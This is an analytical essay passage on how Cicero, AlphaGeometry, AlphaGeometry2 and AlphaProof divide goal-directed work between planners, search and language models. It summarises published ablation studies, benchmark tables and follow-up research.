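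If France and England privately agree on a surprise attack, Cicero must not predict Germany's orders as though Germany knew of the plan. It therefore runs piKL separately with each opponent, using only its own conversation with that opponent. In each of 256 rounds, it picks orders for the pair, fills in the other five players' orders with the faster network, plays out that turn and applies the value function to the resulting board. Unlike AlphaZero's search, Cicero's planner looks only one turn ahead, so any weight it gives to the rest of the game has to come from the value function.

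### Choosing a move

Cicero combines the separate predictions into a joint prediction for all its opponents. To do this it samples 1,000 sets of orders and gives more weight to those in which players who often work together do so. It then chooses its own action:

*a*\* = argmax<sub>*a*</sub> [ *u*(*a*) + λ log τ(*a*) ], with λ = 0.003

At λ = 0.003, human habits have little influence. If one action is 60 times less likely than another under τ, its penalty is larger by 0.003 × ln 60 = 0.0123, so Cicero still ranks it higher if its expected score is more than about 1.2 percentage points higher. At λ = 0.1, the action would need an advantage of 41 points, which almost no single move could provide. Bakhtin and colleagues used a smaller λ for choosing Cicero's own moves than for predicting other players' so that Cicero could avoid human mistakes.

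Imitation has more influence on which actions reach this comparison. If τ assigns an action a very low probability, the action may not be among the 35 candidates, and then the planner never evaluates it.

In the dispute between France and England, Cicero, playing France, chooses its move based on England's reply. If England agrees to leave the English Channel, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will do so, pulls back its own fleet and starts moving armies away from the coast. If England replies that it cannot trust France, Cicero predicts about a 90% chance that England will attack, and attacks first. If England agrees but also asks France to give up Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place, because vacating both positions would make it too vulnerable. England's reply changes Cicero's prediction of what England will do, and Cicero uses its value function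 to judge whether the proposal is worth accepting.

### From a plan to a message

The planner passes its decisions to the dialogue model as an intent, which is a set of planned moves for Cicero and the player it is addressing. Cicero's half is the action it currently plans to play. For the listener's half, Cicero picks the reasonably likely move that would help Cicero most. A move counts as reasonably likely if it is at least a tenth as likely as the listener's most likely move, both in piKL's prediction and in a model of what people tend to discuss. Intents also include a short forecast of later moves, which comes from imitation without any planning.

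To teach the dialogue model to follow intents, the designers needed human messages labeled with intents, but the game records had no such labels. They used a second network to predict what both players would do if the conversation ended at a given message, and labeled the message with that prediction as its intent. The dialogue model then learned to reproduce each message from its intent, the board and the conversation so far. During play, the planner supplies the intent instead.

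Changing only the intent changes the message, even when the board position stays the same. In one of Bakhtin and colleagues' examples, Cicero plays England. If the plan is to take Belgium with French help, the language model writes a message asking France to support the move. If the plan is to help France take Belgium, it writes a message offering support. This is a small version of the replacement test from the previous section, and it shows that the planner sets the message's purpose and the language model supplies the wording.

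Bakhtin and colleagues measured how much this helps by comparing three dialogue models in 126 game situations. One received only the conversation, another also received the board state, and the third, which Cicero uses, received the intent as well. Two expert players rated the messages without knowing which model had written them.

| What the dialogue model saw | Consistent with the board | Consistent with the plan | High quality |
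|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% |
| Conversation, board and intent | 87% | 93% | 37% |

The first model's messages fitted the plan 76% of the time, even though it was never given the plan. Much of what a player says in Diplomacy follows from the conversation or is too vague to contradict anything. Giving the model the intent removed more than half of the inconsistencies that remained after it was given the board. The raters also co-wrote the paper and chose the situations because they were interesting, so the differences between the models are more informative than the percentages.

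Cicero then filters the messages. An ensemble of 16 classifiers, trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, rejected 53% of candidates in the league games. Another filter checks whether a message would make Cicero's planned move look less likely to a reader. If Cicero plans to attack Norway but drafts a promise to leave it alone, this filter should reject the draft. In tests it caught 65% of such contradictions but also discarded 24% of the other messages.

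Cicero's value function scores the wording of messages only in a final filter. Cicero drafts eight messages, predicts how the recipient would respond to each, and estimates how well its intended move would do against that response. If the best and worst estimates differ enough, it discards the three lowest-scoring drafts and picks at random from the rest. A message that reveals an attack to its victim should score badly. Experts compared kept and discarded messages in 127 scenarios and chose the kept message in 62% of the cases where they had a preference.

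The filter selects only weakly among the dialogue model's drafts. Keeping five drafts out of eight can make any given message at most 1.6 times as likely as under the dialogue model alone, and the designers set the threshold so that the filter would act only about 15% of the time. The planner therefore influences the words almost entirely through the intent.

### Why the planner also imitates people

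AlphaZero reached superhuman chess without any human games, but this does not show that Cicero's planner could have done the same. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, some algorithms that learn by playing themselves converge on a policy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee disappears when players can cooperate, because a good move then depends on what the partner expects. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but a driver who learned one convention is dangerous among people who learned the other.

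Bakhtin and colleagues had seen this in Diplomacy without dialogue, where a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly in games with several humans because it had not learned how human allies behave. Language makes the problem worse. In earlier research, negotiating programs trained against each other completed their tasks in language people could not interpret.

The designers therefore kept imitation in the planner's training too. Training followed AlphaZero's pattern, except that the planning algorithm had to stay close to a fixed model of human play. The weight on this constraint, λ, was 0.03, ten times its value in Cicero's final choice of move. As a result, the value function estimates how well a position will turn out if everyone keeps playing in a roughly human way.

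Human data thus affects how Cicero evaluates positions as well as how it writes messages. If the designers had used games from a community where alliances rarely lasted, the value function would probably assign a lower value to positions that depend on an ally. The objective would still be a large share of the score, but imitation helps determine how Cicero tries to achieve it.

### Removing parts in simulated games

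Brown and colleagues also tested altered versions of Cicero in simulated games. One agent played six copies of another, so an agent as good as its opponents should score 14.3%. The opponents were either copies of Cicero or "imitation agents", which take their orders and intents from models of human behaviour and do no planning. The margins of error range from about half a point to two points.

| The single agent | Against six imitation agents | Against six Ciceros |
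|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero without sending or reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
| Cicero with a value function learned only from human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Against other Ciceros, planning matters most. An agent that sends messages but does not plan scores 4.5%, while one that plans but neither sends nor reads messages scores 10.5%. Cicero scores six points lower with a value function trained only on human games, which shows how much the planner depends on good estimates. Removing the intents has no measurable effect on the score, even though experts thought the intents made the messages better.

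The results against imitation agents are very different. A silent Cicero scores less than an average player despite its superior planning, while a more talkative one takes half of the total score. The messages don't need to be sensible, since removing the intents and filters slightly raises the score by letting more messages through. In human games, players who exchange many friendly messages tend to be allies, and the imitation agents had learned to respond to friendly chatter as if it meant an alliance. Cicero exploited this weakness though no component planned to, so the large effect on the score is not evidence that the dialogue model was aiming to win.

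Brown and colleagues conclude that self-play is a poor way to evaluate a dialogue agent. The imitation agents react too much to the amount of talk, while extra messages have almost no effect on the Ciceros, so neither population can show how much the content of a message matters to a person.

### What did talking add against people?

Cicero played 40 games anonymously in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of players who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. These results are strong evidence that the whole system plays well, but we can't tell from them which parts were responsible, because every part of Cicero ran in all 40 games.

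In the same games, Brown and colleagues compared the orders Cicero would have given at the start of each turn, before anyone spoke, with the orders it gave after negotiating. They counted support moves between Cicero and another player in which the supported player made the move. Negotiation improved Cicero's coordination, raising the count from 2.1 to 2.6 per game. The human players coordinated more with each other, at 3.5 per game, while a strong program designed for Diplomacy without dialogue would have reached 1.6.

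Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, studied Cicero's communication more directly. They first ran 180 games between seven copies of Cicero, three of which could communicate while the other four were silent. The three exchanged ordinary messages in 60 games, only information about game actions in another 60, and random messages from old human games in the remaining 60.

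Communication restricted to game actions, the most effective kind, yielded 0.2 more supply centres than random messages (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing as France rather than Russia yielded 2.8 more. Wongkamjan and colleagues take this as evidence that Cicero wins through tactics. It fits the earlier finding that removing intents makes no difference when Ciceros play one another, but the interval includes an advantage of nearly one centre, when the average player holds about five. The experiment also compares sensible messages with random ones rather than with silence, and provides little evidence about how people would respond.

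They then ran 24 games with people recruited from Diplomacy forums. Each game had two to four human players, who knew they would face a computer, and copies of Cicero took the remaining seats. Copies of Cicero won 20 games. Since Cicero held 99 of the 168 seats, it would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance. Cicero also averaged more supply centres than humans with each of the seven countries, with the lead ranging from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

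To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked the human players to enter their planned moves before negotiating, and recorded Cicero's intents. A program then extracted proposed moves from the messages. For example, if Germany planned to move to the North Sea but went to Sweden after England suggested it, England had persuaded Germany. If a player agreed to make a move and then gave a different order, the program counted a broken commitment.

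| Sender and receiver | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages with a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.76% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.57% |

Humans and Cicero both tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but humans succeeded about twice as often with other humans. The persuasion counts are fairly reliable: when the program reported a success, it was right 81% of the time. For broken commitments it was right only 51% of the time, and it could not detect betrayals of a general alliance at all, so those rates are rough. People's impressions were no better. They suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, against 7.1% of messages from humans, although Cicero broke fewer detected commitments. (Whether those broken commitments count as deception is a question for a later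 section.)

The setting may explain part of the gap in persuasion. People knew that some of their opponents were computers and became good at spotting them, and they may have been less willing to go along with a player they suspected was a machine. In the original league games, opponents were not told that a computer was playing, and no message suggested that anyone had noticed.

Cicero's design offers another explanation. The planner has Cicero request moves that the listener is already reasonably likely to make, while the study counts a message as persuasive only when the listener abandons a different plan. Bakhtin and colleagues also acknowledge that Cicero reasoned about dialogue only through the players' actions on the current turn and did not model how a message might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. The dialogue model can write an apology or propose a lasting alliance,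 because people do, but the planner cannot judge whether the apology will help three turns later. A skilled human player might give up a centre now to earn an ally's trust, and then talk about that sacrifice for the rest of the game.

The most informative experiment would have Cicero's planner play with talkative humans without sending any messages itself. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a milder version, with five to ten games in which Cicero could communicate only about moves. Without such a test, it is unclear how many of Cicero's victories over people depended on its messages.

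Most of Cicero's pursuit of victory comes from its planner and value function. Changing the plan changes the messages, and when imitation replaces the planner, the agent loses most of its score even if it can still talk. The dialogue model lets the planner influence other players before they submit their orders, but the dialogue model itself has no measure of whether the messages are helping.

### Language models that choose their own moves

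Cicero separates planning from language partly because the language models of 2022 could imitate Diplomacy players but were poor strategists. Later systems let the language model choose the moves as well. *DipLLM* (Xu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) describes one for no-press Diplomacy, the version without negotiation. The model gives orders to one unit at a time, taking into account the orders it has already given. A player who has 10 units with 26 options each faces about 140 trillion combinations, but the model only has to make 10 successive choices from 26 options.

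The goal entered this model during training. Xu and colleagues collected games from an older program that imitates humans, and used a version of piKL to estimate the value of the possible orders. They then trained the language model towards the policy

π\*(*a*) ∝ exp(β log τ(*a*) + *Q*(*a*))

This is the same compromise between human habit and expected score that Cicero's planner makes, with β setting the weight on habit. In training, each example counts in proportion to exp(*Q*), so an order whose *Q* is higher by 1.1 counts three times as much. Xu and colleagues also prove that choosing orders unit by unit gives the same overall policy as choosing them all together, if the model learns its target exactly.

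The DipLLM paper reports that DipLLM outplays Cicero in no-press games after training on 1.5% as much data. The paper estimates Cicero's data from its use of computer chips, because Cicero's designers had not published a figure. In the comparison with a wider pool of opponents, search was switched off for every agent to save time. This removed Cicero's main strength, but DipLLM was also tested against Cicero with search. Training moved the planner's work into the language model's weights. Even if DipLLM is the better player, its goal came from piKL rather than from language modelling, and the values that piKL used came from a network trained by reinforcement learning.

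Negotiation is a harder test for such agents. *Richelieu* (2024) evaluates a language-model player with and without negotiation, and includes Cicero among the opponents. In *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), Duffy, Paech and colleagues removed more of the specialised parts. They gave ordinary language models a text description of the board, a list of legal moves and a private diary, and had them negotiate and give orders without any Diplomacy training. The models had no value function to score moves or planner to compare them, so the goal was only in the prompt and in whatever the models had learned before.

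In the main benchmark, each model played 20 games as France against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Larger models generally did better, and the results correlated with the models' ratings as chatbots (*r* = 0.65). But between 6% and 14% of their orders were invalid, a mistake Cicero's planner avoids by considering only legal moves. The scores also can't be compared with Cicero's, because the opponents were neither humans nor copies of Cicero. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may play much better.

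One comparison suggests that negotiation can even weaken a strong model's play. OpenAI's o3 scored only 0.65 points more than Moonshot's Kimi K2 when the players could negotiate, a difference that could easily be chance. Without negotiation, its lead grew to 3.1 points. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to take territory from its friends. Such reluctance can affect Cicero's final choice of move less, because Cicero is penalized so little for departing from what its conversations imply.

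The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. With the original instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold their positions 58.9% of the time, which rarely wins anything in Diplomacy. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt in three stages. In the final version, they told the model that holding never wins and that it must name the centres it would capture. Holds fell to 24.1%. With the final prompt, Devstral-Small won 9 games out of 10 as France, up from 3.

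The rules and the model's weights did not change, so the model could already play much better than it did with its first prompt. Some of the improvement may have come from advice, since the new prompt included examples of how to support an attack. But how strongly these players prefer a higher score depends partly on how forcefully someone writes the instructions, whereas in Cicero it is a number in the planner that a designer can change without touching the language model.

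## Which half of AlphaGeometry works towards the theorem?

In Cicero, a planner chooses what to aim for and the language model writes the messages. AlphaGeometry's language model instead chooses which points to add to the diagram, and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them. The language model takes the theorem as input before every suggestion. The engine runs the same way whatever the theorem is, and a stopping rule checks whether the theorem is among its results. This suggests that the language model is the half that works towards the theorem. However, programs that add points without using the theorem have since matched AlphaGeometry's score on its main test, so that score alone does not establish which half does.

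### One extra point

Trinh and colleagues illustrate the loop with a proof that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB = AC. The engine derives everything it can from the premises but does not reach the theorem. The language model then adds one sentence, which makes D the midpoint of BC. Since BD = DC and the triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD, all three pairs of sides are equal. The engine can then prove that the angles at B and C are equal, and the loop ends.

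If the midpoint had not helped, the model would have read the problem again, with D included, and suggested another point. In practice the system explores many constructions in parallel. It samples 32 suggestions for each partial construction, ranks the results by the probability that the language model assigns to its own suggestions, and keeps the best 512. It repeats this for up to 16 rounds, and a full round produces 16,384 candidates. The engine's only feedback is whether it has proved the theorem, so AlphaGeometry has no measure of how close a failed attempt came, unlike Cicero, which has a value function that measures how well a position is going.

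### An engine without a target

The engine alternates between two methods. A deductive database applies rules of the form "if these statements hold, so does this one" wherever they fit. An algebraic component handles angles, lengths and ratios. For example, given *a* − *b* = *b* − *c* and *d* − *c* = *a* − *d*, it deduces that *b* = *d*, because *a* + *c* equals both 2*b* and 2*d*. It finds all such consequences at once with Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations. Each method passes its results to the other until neither can add anything. Trinh and colleagues note that both are deterministic and depend only on the premises.

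Suppose someone keeps the triangle and the point D but asks for a proof that AD is perpendicular to BC. The engine will make the same deductions as before, although it may stop earlier or later, so its deductions are not directed at the theorem. The stopping rule depends on the theorem, but it cannot add a point to the diagram. Only the language model can add different points for a different theorem, and whether it does depends on what it learned.

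### Learning to aim from aimless diagrams

The training data came from running the engine without a target theorem. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion sets of random premises, used the engine to derive what it could from each, and treated the derived statements as theorems. For each theorem, a program traced the proof backwards to find the premises used.

Some of these premises described points that the theorem did not need. In one example, the engine proved that the line HA is perpendicular to BC. Those two lines can be drawn without the points D and E, but the proof uses them. The program therefore removed D and E from the problem and made their construction part of the proof. It also reran the engine without extra points, to discard any that the proof did not need.

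Each example became a string of text containing the premises, then the conclusion, then the proof. To predict the next token, a model has to learn which constructions tend to follow which conclusions. If two examples have the same premises but need different extra points, the model can predict which points come next only from the conclusion. Trinh and colleagues trained the model on 100 million unique theorems with proofs, and then again on the 9 million that needed extra points. None of the Olympiad problems in their main test appeared in the data.

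The model never received a reward for completing a proof. It learned by imitation, like Cicero's dialogue model, but every proof it imitated was successful because the program chose each theorem from statements it had already derived. In the same way, someone who wandered around a city at random, with no destination, would produce useful directions by noting which turns were necessary to reach each place.

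### Thirty Olympiad problems

Trinh and colleagues tested the system on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for secondary-school students.

| System | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Deductive database | 7 |
| Full engine (deductive database and algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine with GPT-4 suggesting constructions | 15 |
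| Full engine with human-designed rules for constructions | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry without pretraining on all the proofs | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without fine-tuning on proofs with extra points | 23 |
| AlphaGeometry with 20% of the training data | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry keeping 8 candidates per round instead of 512 | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry with a search depth of 2 instead of 16 | 21 |

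The engine solves 11 more problems with the trained language model added, but only one more with GPT-4, a general-purpose model, so fluency in mathematical language was not enough. The trained model also did better after pretraining on proofs made up only of the engine's deductions. Trinh and colleagues suggest that a good construction depends on what the engine can do with it, so learning to predict the engine's output helps the model choose which points to add.

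Search matters less than one might expect. When AlphaGeometry keeps 64 times fewer candidates, it solves four fewer problems and still beats the human-designed rules, which ran on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half. Judged by weakening one part at a time, much of AlphaGeometry's ability is in the model's weights. With only thirty problems, differences of two or three mean little, but the gap between 14 and 25 is large. These results suggest that Olympiad geometry needs a trained language model.

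### Algebra without extra points

Wu's method, which the mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published in the 1970s, weakens that conclusion. It turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations. In the triangle example, let B be (0, 0), C be (2, 0) and A be (*x*, *y*). The premise AB = AC becomes 4*x* − 4 = 0, and the claim that the angles at B and C are equal becomes 2*y*(1 − *x*) = 0. The premise gives *x* = 1, which makes the second equation true, so the theorem follows without adding a midpoint. The method uses the theorem's conclusion, but it follows a fixed procedure and has no proposer.

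Trinh and colleagues reported that Wu's method solved 10 of the 30 problems, with up to 48 hours for each. In *Wu's Method Boosts Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (2024), Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues translated the problems by hand for JGEX, a geometry program that includes Wu's method. They solved 15 on a laptop, 14 of them within five seconds. JGEX could not express four of the other problems. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's engine together solved 21, and Wu's method together with the whole of AlphaGeometry solved 27.

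AlphaGeometry had failed to solve the two extra problems in that last figure. It therefore solved 19 of the 21 problems that were solved without a language model, which leaves only six where its language model did something that neither the engine nor Wu's method could do. Wu's method produces proofs that are hard for people to read, and it either finishes quickly or runs out of memory. But its results show that a system can prove many of these theorems without anything that chooses a construction.

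### Points chosen without reading the theorem

The remaining problems might still have needed a proposer that aims for the theorem. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, tried proposers with no neural network. Their program, HAGeo, first runs an engine similar to AlphaGeometry's. If that fails, it adds points in six rounds and runs the engine again. If the theorem is still unproved, it starts over with a new selection of points. It made up to 4,096 attempts at each of the 30 Olympiad problems.

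HAGeo chooses points that have a special property in an accurately drawn diagram. For example, it may add a point where three lines meet, or the midpoint of a segment if that midpoint also lies on a circle. It picks randomly among the points that qualify, and also includes some random constructions. Duan and colleagues compared it with a simpler version that added only random points.

The engine solved 15 problems alone, 25 with random points, and 28 with HAGeo's rules. AlphaGeometry's published score is also 25, but Duan and colleagues count 24 because they found an error in its solution to the first problem of the 2020 Olympiad, where one step assumes without proof that three points lie on a line. If they are right, AlphaGeometry's loop stopped there because of a mistake in the engine, and nothing else in the system would have caught it.

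Random points can do so well partly because many sets are tried. A set that works only once in 5,900 attempts still has an even chance of turning up within 4,096. Many problems also have more than one useful construction, and the more there are, the less a proposer needs to direct its choices towards the theorem. *Euclid-Omni* (2026), which presents another geometry system, compares its constructions with AlphaGeometry's on two of the 30 problems. On one, its model adds only the centre of the circle through A, M and N, where AlphaGeometry adds two other points. On the other, it adds one point where AlphaGeometry adds three.

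A proposer that never receives the theorem can therefore make the whole system succeed, as the random generator did in the lock machine. So AlphaGeometry's score on these problems is not evidence that its language model was aiming for the theorems, though it may have been. A model that uses the theorem should need fewer attempts, so the number of attempts is better evidence of aiming than the number of problems solved.

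#### Harder problems

Duan and colleagues also collected 409 problems that users of a mathematics platform had rated for difficulty from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.47, compared with 2.85 for the 30 Olympiad problems.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 |
| 3–4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 |
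| 4–5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 |
| 5–6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 6–7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 |

This table compares whole systems, so it doesn't show that random points are better than a trained language model. AlphaGeometry kept only 16 candidates per round here instead of 512, so that it could finish on the same machine. Its engine also took an average of 43 seconds on the Olympiad problems, while HAGeo's took less than two. HAGeo's engine can also detect when two differently defined points are the same point, which AlphaGeometry's cannot. The engines may account for much of the difference in results.

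The random points and HAGeo's rules used the same engine, so comparing them is cleaner. The rules solved 59 more problems than the random version in the same number of attempts. With four times as many attempts, the random version solved only 14 more than before. Proposing better points helped far more than additional search, even though HAGeo's rules do not refer to the theorem.

The theorem's truth may still influence which points HAGeo adds, even though no part of the program reads the theorem. The second problem of the 2010 Olympiad asks for a proof that two lines, EI and DG, meet on a certain circle. To state this in HAGeo's language, someone has to add their meeting point, K, to the diagram. Because the theorem is true, K lies on the circle in any accurate drawing. One of HAGeo's rules finds an existing point that lies on several lines and circles, and constructs the same point in another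 way. It could therefore construct the point where DG meets the circle, leaving the engine to show that EI passes through it too.

A direct test of AlphaGeometry would keep the engine and the number of attempts fixed, and change only the theorem given to its language model. Some runs would use the real theorem and others a different theorem about the same diagram, but the stopping rule would always check for the real one. If the wrong theorem made no difference, the model would be adding generally useful points, as HAGeo does. The ablations Trinh and colleagues report change the model's training and the size of the search, but always leave the theorem in the model's input.

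### AlphaGeometry2

The next version, AlphaGeometry2, strengthened both halves. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) translates all 45 geometry problems from the 2000 to 2024 Olympiads into 50 formal problems. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of them, compared with 27 for the original. An average gold medallist would solve about 41. The system was also part of Google DeepMind's silver-medal entry at the 2024 Olympiad.

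AlphaGeometry2's engine runs more than 300 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can handle two names for the same point. Its language models are based on Gemini and learned from about 300 million synthetic theorems. Chervonyi and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, so the models still learned to choose points only by imitating finished proofs.

#### Several searches at once

The original AlphaGeometry ran one beam search, while AlphaGeometry2 runs several kinds of search in parallel. One adds a single point at a time, as before, and another lets the model suggest any number of points at once. A third forces the model's suggestions to begin equally often with each of several relations, such as equal lengths or perpendicular lines, regardless of which the model would otherwise produce most often. Others search deeply with few candidates or shallowly with many.

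The searches also share proven facts through a common database. For example, one search may add a point that does not lead to the theorem but lets the engine prove that two of the original lines are parallel. Every other search can then use that fact. A single search solves 38 of the 50 problems, and the full set of searches solves four more. The designers also trained some models that start from a general mathematical model or take an image of the diagram as input. These did no better individually, but they suggested slightly different points and so improved the combined system.

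#### How much does the model know on its own?

The engine alone solves 16 of the 50 problems. The other 26 that AlphaGeometry2 solves require extra points, and Chervonyi and colleagues tested the models on these with less search. The models solve 2 with only the most probable suggestion and no search tree, and 9 with 32 varied suggestions. Their first choice is therefore usually wrong, but a useful construction is often among their plausible ones. A single search tree solves no more problems when it keeps more than 128 candidates or samples more than 32 suggestions.

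Results from early in training support the findings about random points. After only 250 training steps, one model with a single search tree solves 27 problems, 11 more than the engine alone. Full training adds another 11. A fast engine and a large search can evidently solve many problems with a proposer that has learned very little, but training the proposer further still helps substantially.

AlphaGeometry2 also gives its models more information about the theorem. Before they suggest anything, the engine runs once with the original premises and once with the theorem added as if it were already proved. The models receive the facts from the first run and, separately, the additional facts from the second, which the engine can't yet derive without assuming the theorem. In the triangle example, a model would receive both what follows from AB = AC and what would also follow if the angles at B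 and C were equal. This lets the model work backwards from the theorem as well as forwards from the premises. It is the clearest case of goal information reaching the proposer, but Chervonyi and colleagues do not report how many problems the system solves without the additional facts.

Experts considered some of AlphaGeometry2's constructions creative. The fourth problem of the 2024 Olympiad asks about angles involving L, the midpoint of AB. AlphaGeometry2 added a point E that makes a right angle with A and B, which produced similar triangles connecting L to the rest of the diagram, and it found the proof within 30 seconds. The choice of E looks purposeful. But Duan and colleagues report that HAGeo, which looks for coincidences and has no language model, solved the same problem in under 20 seconds, so the construction is weak evidence that AlphaGeometry2 was aiming at the theorem.

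#### Proofs without the engine

AlphaGeometry2's language models were trained on whole proofs, so they can attempt the deductions that the symbolic engine normally makes. Chervonyi and colleagues had them attempt full proofs of the Olympiad problems, 32 times each, and checked each step. The models made few grammatical errors and most of their steps were valid, but they produced no complete proofs. Larger models did about as well as smaller ones.

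Chervonyi and colleagues take this as evidence that language models could eventually work without such tools. The result is weaker than it sounds, because if each step has a 90% chance of being right, a 50-step proof has only about a 0.5% chance of containing no errors. Counting valid steps also doesn't show whether they lead towards the theorem. The engine's steps are all meant to be valid, but it takes them without regard to the theorem.

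Some later systems have kept the division of labour. *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes Seed-Geometry, in which a neural model adds points and an engine deduces forwards. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead describes InternGeometry, a general reasoning model with 32 billion parameters trained as an agent that can take up to 200 steps on a problem. InternGeometry solved 44 of the same 50 problems, against 43 for Seed-Geometry and 42 for AlphaGeometry2, but these scores are too close to show which design is better. InternGeometry used 13,000 geometry examples, far fewer than AlphaGeometry2's 300 million, although its figure excludes the data its underlying model had already been trained on.

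## What do learning, search and the language model each add in AlphaProof?

AlphaGeometry's engine makes the same deductions whatever the theorem is, but in AlphaProof both the network that suggests proof steps and the tree search that chooses among them take the theorem into account. The evidence suggests that language-model training made the first proofs possible and that reinforcement learning then supplied most of the skill. However, the statements AlphaProof tries to prove almost always come from outside the system.

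### Proving as a one-player game

In AlphaProof's Lean environment, a state consists of the facts available so far and the goals that remain. The network receives the state as text. An action is a tactic, also written as text, and Lean carries it out and returns the new state. Suppose the theorem is that for every number *n* there is a larger prime. One useful tactic defines *p* as the smallest factor of *n*! + 1 that is greater than 1, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The next state includes *p*, and the prover can then show that *p* is prime and larger than *n*.

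The environment rejects any tactic that causes an error or leaves a gap in the part it is supposed to prove. When the search finds a proof, a separate run of Lean checks the whole file and confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Hubert and colleagues compare AlphaProof's proof search to a single-player game with a perfect simulator. AlphaProof keeps one growing tree of partial proofs and can return to any of them, so it never has to commit to a tactic. AlphaZero, in contrast, has to commit to a move before its opponent replies.

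### Which proofs score best

Each tactic costs 1. When a tactic splits a goal into parts that all need proofs, the return counts only the longest branch. If the parts need 3 and 7 tactics, the return is

−1 + min(−3, −7) = −8

If the two subgoals need 5 tactics each, the return is −6, compared with −8 for the split into 3 and 7, although both proofs contain 11 tactics. Adding up the branches would have given −11 both times. Hubert and colleagues, rather than the person who states the theorem, chose to use the minimum because it encourages the system to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. The objective therefore doesn't always favor the shortest proof. A split into 6 and 6 returns −7, which beats the split into 3 and 7 even though it takes 13 tactics.

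The preference for short proofs is also fairly weak in practice, because the search stops at the first proof it finds. The paper's supplement includes AlphaProof's solution to an integral problem from the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics competition. The proof separately considers the case in which there are no real numbers. This step uses an extra tactic, and a person tidying the proof would delete it.

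Counting tactics is a rough measure of effort too, since a single tactic can carry out many steps of a proof. AlphaProof proved an inequality from the 2020 Olympiad with two tactics. The first applies a standard inequality between weighted averages. The second calls `nlinarith`, a program that people wrote to find proofs of inequalities, and gives it a few hints. Some of the search for a proof therefore happens inside Lean's tactics, and part of AlphaProof's skill is choosing when to call them.

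### How the search uses the network

The network has an encoder, which reads the state, and two outputs. A decoder writes six tactics at a time, and a value output estimates the return, which is minus the number of tactics still needed on the longest branch. At each state, the search follows the tactic with the highest value of

*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c*(*s*) · π(*a* | *s*)<sup>1/τ</sup> · √(Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (*N*(*s*, *a*) + 1)

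Here *N*(*s*, *a*) is the number of times the search has followed tactic *a* from state *s*, and π is the network's policy. The first term favours tactics that seem close to a proof. It equals 0.99<sup>*k*−1</sup> if the search estimates that *k* tactics remain, so it is 0.95 for six tactics and 0.93 for eight. The second term favours tactics that the search has rarely followed, and *c*(*s*) sets its weight.

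Hubert and colleagues set τ to 200, which almost erases the differences between the policy's probabilities. If the network gives one tactic 100 times the probability of another, the first gets an exploration bonus only about 2% larger. Once the decoder has written its six tactics, the search therefore treats them nearly equally until their value estimates differ.

The policy has far more influence on which tactics the search can consider. Under these settings, the search requests another six at a promising state only after about 2,150 visits to that state, and a third batch only after about 6,800. A search of 4,000 simulations, each of which follows one path through the tree and extends it, can therefore consider at most 12 tactics at any state, although Lean would accept endlessly many others.

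The tree also has two kinds of branching. When the network suggests several tactics for a goal, only one has to succeed (an OR). When a tactic splits a goal into parts, every part needs a proof (an AND). At a split, the search favours the part it estimates to be hardest, since proving the easy parts is wasted effort if the hard one fails. It then passes the value of the worst part back up the tree, in line with the objective.

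### What each stage of training supplies

AlphaZero can start from random moves, but the same approach would almost certainly fail in Lean, where an action can be any string of text and a random string is hardly ever a valid tactic. The search would find no proofs, so the network would have nothing to learn from.

Language-model training solves this problem. The network first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, which it went through roughly 50 times. Hubert and colleagues removed all Lean code from this data, so the network could learn mathematical language and programming at this stage, but not Lean. It then learned to imitate about 300,000 proof steps from Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. This taught it to write tactics and gave it a first estimate of how long proofs take. The imitation stage took only about 10 TPU days (a TPU day is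 one of Google's neural-network chips running for a day).

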